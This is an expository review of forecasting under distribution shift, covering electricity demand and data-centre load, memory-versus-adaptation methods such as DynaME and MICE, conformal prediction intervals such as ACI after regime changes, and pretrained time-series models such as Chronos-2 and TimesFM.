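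Texas's electricity demand forecast shows how large the uncertainty is. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, published a preliminary forecast that demand would peak at 367,790 megawatts in 2032, more than four times the 2023 record of 85,508. *Texas grid operator forecasts massive growth in demand* (Banner Press, 2026) reports that officials agreed this was probably too high. But demand is growing, and *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that weekly average peaks exceeded a 2023 record for six weeks from late July. Level correction can keep tomorrow's forecast close to such a rising series, but it can do little for the 2032 forecast, because nobody can compute its residual until 2032.

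Once a data centre is running, its demand is often easy to forecast a day ahead. Markovic (2025), in *Forecasting Data Center Load for Operations*, tested three machine-learning methods on four sites, with average errors of 0.5 to 2.9 per cent. In one comparison, carrying recent demand forward had an error of 0.9 per cent, against 0.7 per cent for machine learning. Training on the latest 180 days worked as well as training on all the data since the start, so an operator need not wait a year before fitting a model. Over much shorter horizons, *Regime-Adaptive Weighted Ensemble Learning for Computing-Driven Dynamic Load Forecasting* (2026) reduced errors for AI data centres to below 1 per cent by reweighting several models, without retraining them or labelling the regimes.

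These averages can hide abrupt changes. Markovic shows one case where load fell by 68 per cent in two hours. NERC has recorded several events, mostly in 2024 or 2025, in which large customers unexpectedly cut their demand by 1,000 megawatts or more. Some facilities disconnect or switch to backup power when a fault elsewhere on the grid disturbs the voltage, and forecasters cannot predict that fault from past demand. NERC's *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026) adds that operators' forecasting methods may miss rapid changes caused by a customer's business decisions.

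The customer often knows about such decisions in advance. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) therefore calls whoever controls a facility's demand the best source of a short-term forecast, and it recommends that grid operators require plans for the next seven days. It also mentions Texas facilities that switched from data centres to cryptocurrency mining after their connections were approved. But the guidance is voluntary, as Henry notes in *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*, and NERC's standards do not yet require large customers to share their plans.

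## Choosing between memory and fast adaptation

After a shift, a forecaster that can both recall old regimes and learn new ones can mistake a recurring shift for a novel one and discard knowledge that still applies, or mistake a novel shift for a recurring one and use knowledge that no longer applies.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose a forecaster treats every weekend in the demand series before the fall as a new regime. On Saturday it uses the weekday average, and the error of 40 adds 1,600 to the expected squared error. On Sunday it repeats Saturday's demand, which adds only 25 for noise, but on Monday it is wrong by 40 again. Using the stored averages would avoid nearly all of this added error, which recurs every week.

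After weekday demand falls to 80, a forecaster that recalls the stored average of 100 adds 400 to its expected squared error every weekday, or 2,000 a week, for as long as it uses that average. A forecaster that starts a new average after Monday's error also adds 400 that day, but only about 52 in total from Tuesday to Friday.

How much recall saves depends on how slowly the model would relearn the regime. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recall or Relearn?*, measure this for classification streams. The weights of their classifier are fixed, and it picks up a regime by reading up to 1,000 labelled examples alongside each new case. To recall a regime, their program, MICE, restores stored examples from it. They prove that, under certain conditions, the gain from recall is the average gap between two accuracies, one with the stored examples and one with only the examples seen since the shift.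 (Batches where the stored examples do worse count as zero, and there is a small extra term for the first batch.)

On artificial streams with known regimes, the easiest regimes took 50 examples to learn and the hardest took more than 1,000. MICE was up to 8.5 percentage points more accurate on the hardest regimes than a program that clears its memory whenever a detector signals drift. On six standard artificial streams, where about 200 examples are enough to learn a regime, it was only 0.1 points more accurate. The return of a regime is therefore not enough reason to store it.

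### Sharing weight between forecasters

An operator who can't tell which kind of shift has occurred can blend several forecasters and give more weight to those with lower recent losses. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, introduced the basic rule, called fixed share. With n forecasters, where forecaster i has weight w_i and latest loss ℓ_i, the rule first rewards low losses:

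v_i = w_i · e^(−ηℓ_i) / (sum over all j of w_j · e^(−ηℓ_j))

It then redistributes a small share α of the total weight equally:

new w_i = (1 − α) · v_i + α/n

The number η sets how strongly the weights respond to losses. The second step keeps every forecaster's weight at or above α/n, so none can become too small to recover.

Suppose the blend contains a forecaster that uses stored averages and one that adapts quickly. Each day, the better forecaster's weight grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) relative to the other's. If the stored averages win for 100 days and then a novel shift occurs, the rule without sharing needs another 100 days to equalize the two weights. With sharing at α = 0.02, the fast forecaster's weight never drops below 0.01, and it passes one half after four days of better forecasts.

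The cost of this hedge grows with the number of switches. Robinson and Herbster (2021), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, give a limit on the rule's extra loss over T steps, compared with the best sequence of forecasters that switches k times:

c · [(k + 1) · ln n + k · ln((T − 1)/k) + k]

The constant c depends on the loss function. With two forecasters, c = 1, and a year of daily data, the limit is about 8 for one permanent shift but about 307 if the best forecaster changes at the start and end of every weekend. It is therefore better to build the weekly cycle into each forecaster and use the weights for rarer shifts.

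Robinson and Herbster also improved the guarantee for blends that remember which forecasters did well in the past. Unless n is very large, the older guarantee beats fixed share's only when the best sequence uses few forecasters relative to its number of switches. Under mild conditions on n, the new guarantee beats fixed share's whenever at least one switch returns to an earlier forecaster.

In *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues (2012) adapted fixed share to forecasters that issue predictions only in some conditions, and applied it to day-ahead electricity demand in France and Slovakia. The feedback delay slows fixed share, as it does any rule based on losses.

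### How DynaME combines the two

DynaME, short for Dynamic Multi-period Experts, is the system that Hong and colleagues built to handle both recurring and novel shifts. It adds a set of small regressions to an ordinary neural forecaster and works as follows:

1. It takes the last 336 or 672 observations and applies a Fourier transform, which splits a series into regular waves. It picks up to four of the strongest cycles.
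2. For each cycle of length p, it collects past pairs of look-back window and outcome from the same phase: p steps ago, 2p steps ago and so on. A preset limit allows between 4 and 16 pairs.
3. The neural forecaster turns each window into a list of numbers, called features. For each cycle, a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, predicts the outcomes from these features.
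4. The neural forecaster also makes its own forecast in the usual way. This part of the system is the general model.
5. A small gating network reads the features of the present window and gives each forecast a weight. The weights sum to 1, and the weighted average is the final forecast.

If the rows of Z are the features of the past windows, the rows of Y are the outcomes that followed, and z holds the features of the present window, each regression's forecast is

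forecast = z Zᵀ (Z Zᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Y

Here I is the identity matrix and λ, the strength of the penalty, is 0.0001. The forecast combines past outcomes, weighted by how the present window's features relate to those of the past windows. If there is only one past window and its features match the present ones, the forecast is almost exactly what followed that window. DynaME then behaves like the method that repeats last week's value.

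This form of the equation also makes it practical to refit the regressions at every step, because the matrix to invert has one row per past example (at most 16) instead of one per feature. With PatchTST as the neural forecaster, a step took 0.049 seconds, compared with 0.125 for the more direct calculation and 0.042 for PROCEED, the method that estimates recent drift. The general model and the gating network are trained by gradient steps on the newest complete pair, so despite the feedback delay they use only outcomes that have already been observed.

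The regressions' memory is short. At most, 672 observations cover four weeks of hourly data, one week of 15-minute data and less than five days of the weather dataset, which has a reading every ten minutes. DynaME can use last Saturday to forecast this Saturday in an hourly series, but any knowledge of last winter has to survive in the weights of the neural forecaster. (The printed formula for a cycle's length divides the look-back length L by the wave's frequency. With L = 96 it could never produce the weekly cycle of 168 hours that Hong and colleagues give as an example, so they presumably meant the length of the whole buffer.)

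### The danger signal

After a novel shift, every example available to the regressions comes from an old regime. DynaME therefore moves weight to the general model when the forecast error departs sharply from its recent average. At each step it computes

average = 0.95 · old average + 0.05 · latest MSE

d = 1 − exp(−0.01 · (latest MSE − average)²)

and calls d the danger signal. It then shifts a share γ of the total weight to the general model:

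γ = β + d · (1 − β)

The general model always receives at least β, which Hong and colleagues set to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The gating network divides the rest.

With β = 0.1, if the latest MSE is 1 above the average, d is about 0.01 and the share γ hardly changes, at 0.11. If the MSE is 10 above the average, d is 0.63 and γ rises to 0.67. The general model therefore gets most of the weight only after a large jump in error.

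As printed, however, the formula squares the deviation, so an MSE that is 10 below the average also gives d = 0.63. This can happen when the error drops suddenly after a long period of high error has raised the average. DynaME would then move weight away from the regressions just as the blend had started to work again. Counting only positive deviations would fix this.

The signal is also weaker at long horizons, because a shift enters the MSE one step at a time. Suppose that, in forecasts issued before a shift, the squared error rises by 20 at every step after the shift. With H = 24, the MSE climbs by 20 over 24 steps while the running average lags well behind, and d reaches 0.72. With H = 96, the MSE climbs more slowly, the running average stays closer to it, and d peaks at only 0.14. The signal also depends on the scale of the data. On road traffic, where DynaME's MSE averages about 0.4,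 tripling the error would leave d below 0.01.

### Results

Hong and colleagues tested DynaME on five public datasets with three neural forecasters: PatchTST, iTransformer and xPatch, which runs two simpler networks side by side. They trained each model on the first quarter of the data and tested it on the rest, at horizons of 24, 48 and 96 steps. They compared DynaME with PROCEED, DSOF, SOLID and plain fine-tuning by gradient steps.

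DynaME had the lowest MSE in 44 of the 45 settings, beating the best rival by 0.2 to 13 per cent. The exception was road traffic with iTransformer at 24 steps, where plain fine-tuning scored 0.392 and DynaME 0.395. With the other two forecasters, DynaME led on traffic by 5 to 13 per cent. That lead is consistent with the two traffic episodes in which a regression on four weekly examples beat PROCEED, which had extrapolated from the most recent changes.

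The smaller leads should be treated with some caution. In *How Evaluation Choices Shape the Measured Benefit of Online Adaptation*, Fujimoto and Nishi (2026) varied only how long they trained a model before freezing it for comparison. This changed the measured benefit of online updates by 3.0 to 18.8 percentage points across six combinations of dataset and model. If the initial training is too short, part of the measured benefit comes from completing that training, and if it is too long, part comes from correcting overfitting to the old data. Fujimoto and Nishi did not test DynaME, but a lead of 1 or 2 per cent could easily depend on evaluation choices like this one.

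The danger signal matters more than the size of the leads suggests. Hong and colleagues removed it in tests on ETTh2 and the electricity consumption data (ECL). The table gives the MSE at 24 steps.

| Dataset and neural forecaster | Plain fine-tuning | DynaME without the signal | DynaME |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2, PatchTST | 2.062 | 1.906 | 1.676 |
| ETTh2, iTransformer | 1.934 | 2.318 | 1.854 |
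| ETTh2, xPatch | 1.895 | 2.281 | 1.845 |
| ECL, PatchTST | 4.225 | 4.905 | 4.073 |
| ECL, iTransformer | 3.899 | 4.719 | 3.834 |
| ECL, xPatch | 4.329 | 5.136 | 4.177 |

Without the signal, DynaME did worse than plain fine-tuning in five of the six cases. On these two datasets, the regressions evidently sometimes make forecasts much worse, and DynaME does better than fine-tuning only because the signal limits that harm.

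The gating network also helped most on volatile data. With PatchTST on ETTh2, giving every forecast equal weight instead raised the MSE from 1.676 to 3.001, and learning one fixed set of weights raised it to 2.556. On road traffic, the same changes raised the MSE only from 0.376 to 0.407 and 0.386. Replacing the Fourier step with fixed daily and weekly cycles raised the MSE by 11 per cent on ETTh2 and 7 per cent on ECL, but barely changed it on traffic (0.378 against 0.376). An engineer who already knows that a series follows daily and weekly cycles may not need the Fourier step.

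Hong and colleagues compared DynaME only with other adaptive methods, so their main results don't show whether it beats a frozen model. *DBCM* (Jeon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison, using iTransformer on six datasets at horizons from 96 to 720 steps. DynaME's average MSE was 0.3614, about 2 per cent below the frozen model's 0.3687, but it did worse in nine of the 24 settings. Three of those were on exchange rates, which have no obvious daily or weekly cycle, and its error there was 5 to 8 per cent higher. It improved most on 15-minute electricity-transformer data, where its MSE was 13 per cent lower at 96 steps.

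Jeon and colleagues' method keeps the forecaster frozen and trains small correction modules on its inputs and outputs. It beat the frozen model in all 24 settings, and its average score was 0.3444. The comparison with DynaME probably favors Jeon and colleagues' method, because its score uses forecasts that the method revises after some outcomes have arrived. This advantage doesn't affect the nine cases where DynaME lost to a frozen model.

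### Error spikes are not labels

The main objection to Hong and colleagues' account of novel shifts is that nobody labelled the shifts independently. They tested the danger signal on ETTh2 and ECL because both contain sharp error spikes, which they call a clear indicator of emergent drift. But a faulty reading, a burst of noise or a holiday the model never learned can also cause a spike. The test shows that moving weight to the general model helps when errors jump, but not that the jumps were novel shifts or that DynaME can tell novel shifts from recurring ones.

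Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta (2026), in *Black-Mamba*, similarly criticize methods that respond to every large error. Their own method updates the model only when a running total of errors passes a threshold, as in CUSUM, except that older errors gradually count for less. They also checked the standard forecasting datasets for changes that the available inputs could not explain. They found material drift only in exchange rates and road traffic, not in ETTh2 or ECL, the two datasets in the danger-signal test. Their definition of drift is narrower than Hong and colleagues', so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other, but this result makes it harder to assume that the spikes in ETTh2 and ECL mark new regimes.

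Artificial series avoid the labelling problem, because the researchers decide when each regime starts and whether it has occurred before. Kumar, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *RG-TTA*, built eight of them, including one with three regimes that return in a cycle, one with a single break in trend and one with a shock followed by recovery. Their method compares each batch of 750 observations with stored regimes and gives the best match a similarity between 0 and 1. It then sets

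learning rate = base rate · (1 + 0.67 · (1 − similarity))

so the model learns up to 67 per cent faster from unfamiliar data. It reloads a stored model only if the similarity is at least 0.75 and that model's error on the new batch is at least 30 per cent below the current model's.

On the series with returning regimes, a version of this method had the lowest error in every setting. Three of the six methods compared were versions of it, so one of them would come first in about half the settings by chance alone. The method never reloaded a stored model on these series, because the current model never fell far enough behind. Kumar and colleagues credit the variable learning rate and a rule for when to stop training on each batch. In a further test on four series, storing one model worked as well as storing five. Memory may therefore add little to a model that adapts quickly, even when regimes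 return.

Removing MICE's stored examples lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on artificial streams, but by only 0.35 points on 29 real streams, whose regimes nobody has labelled. To guard against false recall, MICE blends its forecasts with those of a model that uses only the latest 1,000 examples, weighting the two according to their losses over roughly the last ten batches. With this blending, MICE's accuracy was at most 0.25 points below that model's on any real stream, compared with up to 2.3 points without it.

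A longer window, covering the latest 3,000 examples, competed better with MICE. It was more accurate than MICE on 21 of the 29 real streams and took less than half the computing time. MICE was still 0.31 points better on average because it did much better on a few streams that drift sharply, including one with a daily cycle, where it led by 6.9 points.

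## Prediction intervals after a shift

A grid operator who forecasts tomorrow's demand also has to decide how much spare capacity to hold in case the forecast is wrong. A prediction interval gives a range for the outcome, and a 90 per cent interval should contain the outcome 90 per cent of the time. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval. After a shift, coverage can drop far below the stated figure, as it did for FluSight's influenza forecasts in late 2022.

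### Intervals from past residuals

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in the 1990s, turns any forecaster's past residuals into an interval. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Keep some data, called the calibration set, out of the forecaster's training.
2. Compute the forecaster's residuals on the calibration set, ignore their signs and sort them by size.
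3. With 99 residuals and a target of 90 per cent, take the 90th smallest and call it q.
4. Issue the interval from forecast − q to forecast + q.

The argument for this procedure assumes that the 99 old residuals and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. The next residual is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than q. The argument works for any forecaster and any noise distribution, although a poor forecaster will have wide intervals.

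In the demand series, q is about 8.2, so the weekday interval runs from about 92 to 108. After weekday demand falls to 80, only about one weekday in 100 lands inside it. Nearly every new residual is larger than all the old ones, so the residuals are no longer exchangeable. The weekend intervals still work, which leaves coverage over the whole week at about 26 per cent. Coverage would also fall, to 59 per cent, if the standard deviation of the noise doubled to 10 while the averages stayed the same.

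Dependence between neighbouring residuals also violates exchangeability, but it seems to matter less than drift. In simulations for *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), split conformal prediction reached its target of 90 per cent coverage on three stationary series, but coverage fell to about 84 per cent when the series shifted.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use an interval's own misses to correct it. Their method, ACI, replaces the target miss rate a with a working rate r when it chooses q. After each outcome it updates r:

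r ← r + g · (a − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and g is the step size. A miss lowers r and widens the next interval, while a hit raises r a little and narrows the next interval.

Whatever the data do, the share of misses over T steps differs from a by at most

(max(r₁, 1 − r₁) + g) / (gT)

where r₁ is the starting rate. The proof has two steps. First, r cannot go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0 the interval is infinite and cannot miss, so r rises. Above 1 the interval is empty and must miss, so r falls. Second, adding up all T updates gives

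final r = r₁ + g · (aT − number of misses)

Because the final r is bounded, the number of misses can differ from aT by at most a fixed amount, which is 91 when a = 0.1 and g = 0.01. The guarantee therefore allows anywhere from 9 to 191 misses in 1,000 daily forecasts. It becomes tight only over much longer periods, such as 10,000 days (27 years), when the miss rate must lie between 9.1 and 10.9 per cent.

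Suppose a novel shift is so large that no interval built from the old residuals contains the outcome. Each miss lowers r by 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. Starting from 0.1, r is 0.001 after 11 misses and −0.008 after 12, so the 13th interval is infinite. Each infinite interval raises r by only 0.001, so ACI produces nine of them before r is positive again. The next interval is finite and misses, and the cycle repeats. Coverage from then on is exactly 90 per cent, but the intervals are useless because each one is either infinite or misses the outcome.

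Adding new residuals to the calibration set avoids this problem. Suppose the set holds the latest 100 weekday residuals. With r fixed at 0.1, q stays among the old residuals until 11 large new ones have arrived. With ACI and g = 0.01, it takes only six, because r has by then dropped to 0.046, which is less than the new residuals' 6 per cent share of the set. With g = 0.05 it takes two, but in calm periods every chance miss would cut r by 0.045, so the intervals would keep changing width for no reason. Gibbs and Candès used g = 0.005.

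Some programs instead avoid infinite intervals by keeping r between limits such as 0.01 and 0.35. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) shows that this gives up the guarantee. In the example with only old residuals, if r stopped at 0.01, all the intervals would be finite but would miss the actual values.

### Coverage over a year and coverage tomorrow

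A 90 per cent interval allows about 36 misses in a year of daily forecasts. If all 36 came in a row after a factory closed, and the intervals were slightly too wide the rest of the year, coverage for the year would still be 90 per cent. ACI's guarantee limits the number of misses but not their timing. Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on stock-market volatility, but they measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days, which can also hide several very bad weeks.

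Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, distinguishes an auditor, who checks a finished period's miss rate, from a dispatcher, who needs the next interval to work. On 1 October 2021, Australia's electricity market moved to five-minute settlement. In New South Wales, a 90 per cent interval fixed beforehand covered the daily price on only 51.5 per cent of the next 400 days. AgACI, which blends several copies of ACI with different step sizes, had coverage within 1.2 percentage points of 90 per cent over the same period, which would have satisfied the auditor. But Li also compared each interval's width with the residuals still to come, and by that measure AgACI's coverage was off by an average of 36 percentage points. The settlement change may not explain all of this, because a supply crisis sharply raised Australian power prices in mid-2022.

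The two aims can also conflict when nothing shifts. Even a perfect 90 per cent interval has lucky and unlucky runs, and its number of misses over a million steps has a standard deviation of 300. ACI with g = 0.01 has to stay within 91 of the target, which it can do only by making intervals too wide after bad luck and too narrow after good luck. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that any method must make individual intervals worse if it holds the number of misses over T steps much closer to its target than √T. A looser limit need not make them noticeably worse. Their method uses split conformal prediction and overrides it only when the number of misses is about to break the limit.

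### When the regime has occurred before

If a regime returns, its earlier residuals show how wide the interval should be. Suppose the noise in the demand series had a standard deviation of 5 on weekdays and 15 at weekends. A single interval for all days would need a half-width of about 14.3 to reach 90 per cent coverage overall, but it would cover 99.6 per cent of weekdays and only 66 per cent of weekend days. Separate calibration sets give half-widths of 8.2 for weekdays and 24.7 for weekends, each with 90 per cent coverage.

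When regimes aren't labeled, a program has to determine which past residuals are relevant. *Conformal Prediction for Time Series with Modern Hopfield Networks* (Auer, Gauch and colleagues, 2023) presents HopCPT, a method that trains a neural network to do this. HopCPT compares present conditions with each stored time step and gives similar steps more weight. During training, the network learns to predict each step's absolute error as a weighted average of the absolute errors at other steps. HopCPT then builds the interval from the weighted errors.

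An earlier theorem by Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues explains why such weights can help. It limits the shortfall in coverage to

sum over past steps i of (weight of i) · (distance for i)

The distance for step i measures how much the data's joint distribution would change if step i and the new step swapped places. This distance is small when both steps come from the same regime, so concentrating the weight on those steps keeps the shortfall small.

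HopCPT did best where regimes were distinct. On three years of solar radiation data, with a forecaster built from decision trees, its average interval width was 37.7, compared with 67.1 for ACI and 170.2 for split conformal prediction. All three had coverage within one percentage point of 90 per cent. On air quality in Beijing, with a neural forecaster, HopCPT's weights made almost no difference to the width, which was 62.7 compared with 63.0 for split conformal prediction.

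Several later methods combine similarity weights with ACI. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (Sun and Yu, 2025) instead switches between sets of residuals according to the state of the series. It is unclear how much learned similarity adds. Opoku and Banahene reported that their method, which gives more weight to periods with a similar mix of frequencies, produced intervals narrower than ACI's by 28 per cent on household electricity demand and 42 per cent on hourly temperature. They withdrew both figures in 2026 after finding that their method had used a better point forecast than ACI. With the same forecasts and step size, the widths differed by at most 0.43 per cent.

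Opoku and Banahene got better results with a simpler measure of similarity, the hour of the day. With a regression forecaster, ACI's coverage at a given hour was off by an average of 5.3 points for electricity and 6.9 for temperature. When they gave more weight to residuals from similar hours, these errors fell to 1.7 and 1.2 points, not far above what chance alone would produce. Their frequency measure could not achieve this because its value is the same throughout a daily cycle. For a periodic shift, then, the calendar is probably the best basis for choosing residuals.

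### When the regime is new

Before the first outcome in a new regime, only outside information or judgement can justify a wider interval. If n residuals from the new regime are exchangeable with the next one, the next one will be no larger than the largest of them with probability n/(n + 1). A finite conformal interval therefore needs at least nine residuals from the new regime to guarantee 90 per cent coverage. The feedback delay lengthens the wait for these residuals.

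A forecaster who knows the date of a change in advance can discard the old residuals on that date. Li simulated this with an average that shifted by five standard deviations of the noise. The table gives the average distance, in percentage points, between the next interval's true coverage and 90 per cent. The version of ACI in this test adjusts the interval's half-width directly.

| Method | No shift, 10th forecast | No shift, 50th | Large shift, 10th forecast | Large shift, 50th |
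|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all residuals | 1.1 | 1.0 | 89.9 | 89.4 |
| Discard old residuals | 9.7 | 3.6 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| ACI | 6.5 | 6.1 | 12.3 | 8.1 |
| AgACI | 2.6 | 2.6 | 27.5 | 5.2 |

If a forecaster discards old residuals, the prediction interval depends only on new data, so the result is almost the same whether or not a shift occurs. The error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of new residuals. If no shift occurs, the forecaster loses useful data.

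An announced change is weak evidence that a model's residuals will shift. Li examined nine announced changes in power markets and at the US Federal Reserve. Intervals fixed before each change covered within two points of 90 per cent of days after four changes, 98 or 99 per cent after two, and 77, 66 and 51.5 per cent after the other three. When Li discarded old residuals at each of 38 Federal Reserve decisions, coverage of changes in the ten-year Treasury yield was off by 12.8 points on the tenth day, compared with 8.8 for adaptive conformal inference (ACI).

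Widening an interval also handles a level shift poorly. Once the calibration set holds only new residuals, the demand series' weekday interval is 100 ± 26.4, or about 74 to 126, although demand rarely exceeds 90. HopCPT keeps the signs of the residuals and computes the upper and lower limits separately. Doing the same here would give an interval of about 72 to 88, which corrects both the level and the width.

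### Tests on economic data

*Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (Oancea, 2026) compares seven methods on 48 series, including inflation in every EU country through the surge of 2021–23. Oancea's own method, DRACP, gives more weight to past residuals that are recent or come from similar conditions, and also adjusts the working miss rate as ACI does. FACI blends several ACI step sizes, and SAOCP blends correctors that start at different times. The table shows six of the seven, all with a target of 90 per cent coverage. The last column ranks them on a score that adds an interval's width to 20 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside it.

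| Method | Average coverage (%) | Lowest on any series (%) | Series below 80% | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 78.1 | 52.4 | 22 | 5.56 |
| Rolling calibration set | 84.1 | 65.5 | 16 | 5.52 |
| ACI | 88.4 | 79.5 | 1 | 4.38 |
| FACI | 88.3 | 80.8 | 0 | 2.73 |
| SAOCP | 86.8 | 75.0 | 5 | 2.19 |
| DRACP | 89.0 | 80.7 | 0 | 3.10 |

Most of the improvement in coverage comes from feedback on misses. ACI raises average coverage by about 10 points over split conformal prediction, and DRACP adds only another 0.6 points. Oancea found that the similarity weights accounted for only a small part of DRACP's reliability. In plots of German and Romanian inflation, DRACP widened its intervals sooner than FACI during the surge, but two countries are weak evidence. The 28 inflation series also went through the same surge, so they are not independent tests.

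SAOCP ranked best on the combined score, even though it covered less than 85 per cent of outcomes on 20 series, because its narrow intervals outweighed the extra misses. A central bank that publishes 90 per cent intervals might still prefer DRACP or FACI, since the public can check how often outcomes fall inside the published intervals.

In simulations of one-step-ahead forecasts with an abrupt shift, split conformal prediction covered 52.3 per cent of outcomes and ACI covered 90.0 per cent. At one step ahead, ACI could adjust immediately after each miss. At longer horizons, feedback arrives later, which weakens every adaptive method. For forecasts 12 steps ahead on the real series, Oancea found that coverage fell to 84.2 per cent for DRACP, 82.2 per cent for FACI and 78.6 per cent for SAOCP. At that horizon, split conformal prediction and the rolling calibration set, the two methods that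 do not adjust for misses, had the best combined scores. On one series, up to 17 per cent of DRACP's intervals were infinite, and its score excludes those forecasts.

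## How pretrained forecasting models behave under drift

A pretrained forecaster, or time-series foundation model, is trained once on a large collection of series. An operator then gives it the recent values of a series, and it returns a forecast without changing its weights. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, call this zero-shot forecasting. The term describes how the operator uses the model, and the series may still have been in the training data.

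### From recent values to a forecast

Amazon's Chronos-2 has 120 million parameters, and its training data combine real and artificial series. As Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, describe it, the model works as follows:

1. It rescales the look-back window by the window's own mean and standard deviation.
2. It cuts the window into short stretches, called patches, and a small network turns each patch into a list of numbers.
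3. Attention layers combine these lists, using weights that depend on the data. Some layers combine the patches of one series, and others combine series that the operator has grouped together.
4. A final network produces quantiles for every step of the horizon. The 90 per cent quantile, for example, is a level that the outcome should stay below nine times in ten.
5. The model undoes the rescaling.

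Chronos-2 can take up to 8,192 past steps as input and forecast up to 1,024 steps ahead. An operator can also supply inputs whose future values are known, such as holidays.

Google's TimesFM 2.5 has 200 million parameters and dates from September 2025, according to *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025). It reads a series in patches of 32 values, combines each patch only with earlier ones, and predicts the values that follow. The predicted stretch can be longer than the input patch (*A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting*, 2023), so a long forecast needs fewer rounds of feeding predictions back in as inputs. Google released a successor, TimesFM-3, in August 2026.

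### Can a model with no local parameters go stale?

Bell, Carfi and colleagues (2026) argue in *CLOUDADV* that zero-shot models suit drifting data. When the load on a cloud server changes, a model fitted to that server goes out of date. Engineers then have to notice the change, collect new data, and retrain, check and redeploy the model. A zero-shot model has no parameters fitted to the server that could go out of date, and its next look-back window already contains some of the new behaviour.

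Having no parameters fitted to the local series is a real advantage, but it prevents only one kind of failure. The rule that repeats yesterday's demand has no fitted parameters either, and in the demand series before the fall it was wrong by 40 every Saturday and Monday. A forecaster without local parameters depends on its input window and on what it learned from other series. If neither contains the relevant pattern, the forecast will be wrong even when the data are recent.

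Bell and colleagues compared Chronos-2 with TSMixer, a small network that they trained separately for each of seven machines. In day-ahead forecasts of processor load, the average percentage error was 12.7 for Chronos-2 and 18.8 for TSMixer. In the monthly planning setting, TSMixer had the lower error, at 15.0 against 16.6. They acknowledge that they did not vary drift experimentally, so these figures don't show whether Chronos-2's advantage grows after a shift.

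### Why forecasts follow the level

Rescaling each window helps with one kind of drift, and a short proof shows why. Let x be the look-back window, m(x) its mean and s(x) its standard deviation, which must be above zero. A forecaster with per-window normalization has the form

f(x) = s(x) · g(z) + m(x), where z = (x − m(x)) / s(x)

Here g stands for everything the network does between the rescaling and its reversal. Now multiply every value in the window by a positive number a and add b. The mean becomes a · m(x) + b and the standard deviation becomes a · s(x), so

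new z = (ax + b − a · m(x) − b) / (a · s(x)) = (x − m(x)) / s(x)

The network receives the same z as before and produces the same g(z). Undoing the new rescaling multiplies g(z) by a · s(x), which is a times the old factor, and then adds the new mean, a · m(x) + b. The result is a times the old forecast, plus b:

f(ax + b) = a · f(x) + b

The forecast therefore changes exactly as the data did, whatever g is.

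If we ignore the noise, the permanent fall in the demand series is a change of this kind, because halving the old values and adding 30 gives the new ones. Weekday demand falls from 100 to 80, and weekend demand stays at 60. Over whole weeks, both the old and new patterns rescale to 0.63 on weekdays and −1.58 at weekends, so a pretrained forecaster that could forecast the old pattern can forecast the new one without an update.

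The proof applies only once the whole window comes from the new regime, because a window that spans the fall is not a rescaled copy of any earlier window. A window of 512 daily observations takes nearly 17 months to drop all the old data. Until then, the forecast depends on what the network has learned about jumps.

*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) tested TimesFM-3 and standard statistical methods on artificial series whose level jumped by ten times the standard deviation of the noise, 70 per cent of the way through the window. TimesFM-3 was slightly more accurate. Its 80 per cent intervals contained 83 to 89 per cent of outcomes. The statistical methods' intervals were about twice as wide and contained 97 per cent or more, because the jump had inflated those methods' estimates of the noise.

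Pretrained models did much worse on a series that had risen and then levelled off near 200. Over the next 48 steps the series stayed flat, but the average forecast fell to 146 for Chronos-2, 128 for TimesFM-3 and 98 for TimesFM 2.5. Ebrahim and colleagues could not establish why.

### Nine shifts in road traffic

A large shift does not necessarily harm a model that can follow changes of level and scale. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) tested this on road traffic, measuring the size of each shift by the Wasserstein-1 distance between the readings before and after it. For two sets of equal size, this distance is the average gap between readings when both sets are sorted and paired in order. If every reading rises by 50, the distance is 50, but a normalized forecaster's error does not change.

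The data came from 1,248 sensors. Those in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area recorded speed every five minutes, and those in San Diego counted vehicles every 15 minutes. In each dataset, Bishi and colleagues compared weekends with weekdays, off-peak with peak hours, and one cluster of sensors with the rest. Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, neither trained on the data, forecast the next 12 steps from the latest 512. The table gives the change in MAE under each shift. Distances are comparable only within a dataset.

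| Dataset | Shift | Distance | Chronos-2 (%) | TimesFM 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Weekend | 4.3 | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| Los Angeles | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3 | −35.5 |
| Los Angeles | Other sensors | 5.5 | +18.7 | +20.6 |
| Bay Area | Weekend | 4.2 | −51.4 | −48.1 |
| Bay Area | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9 | −54.7 |
| Bay Area | Other sensors | 3.5 | −19.9 | −20.1 |
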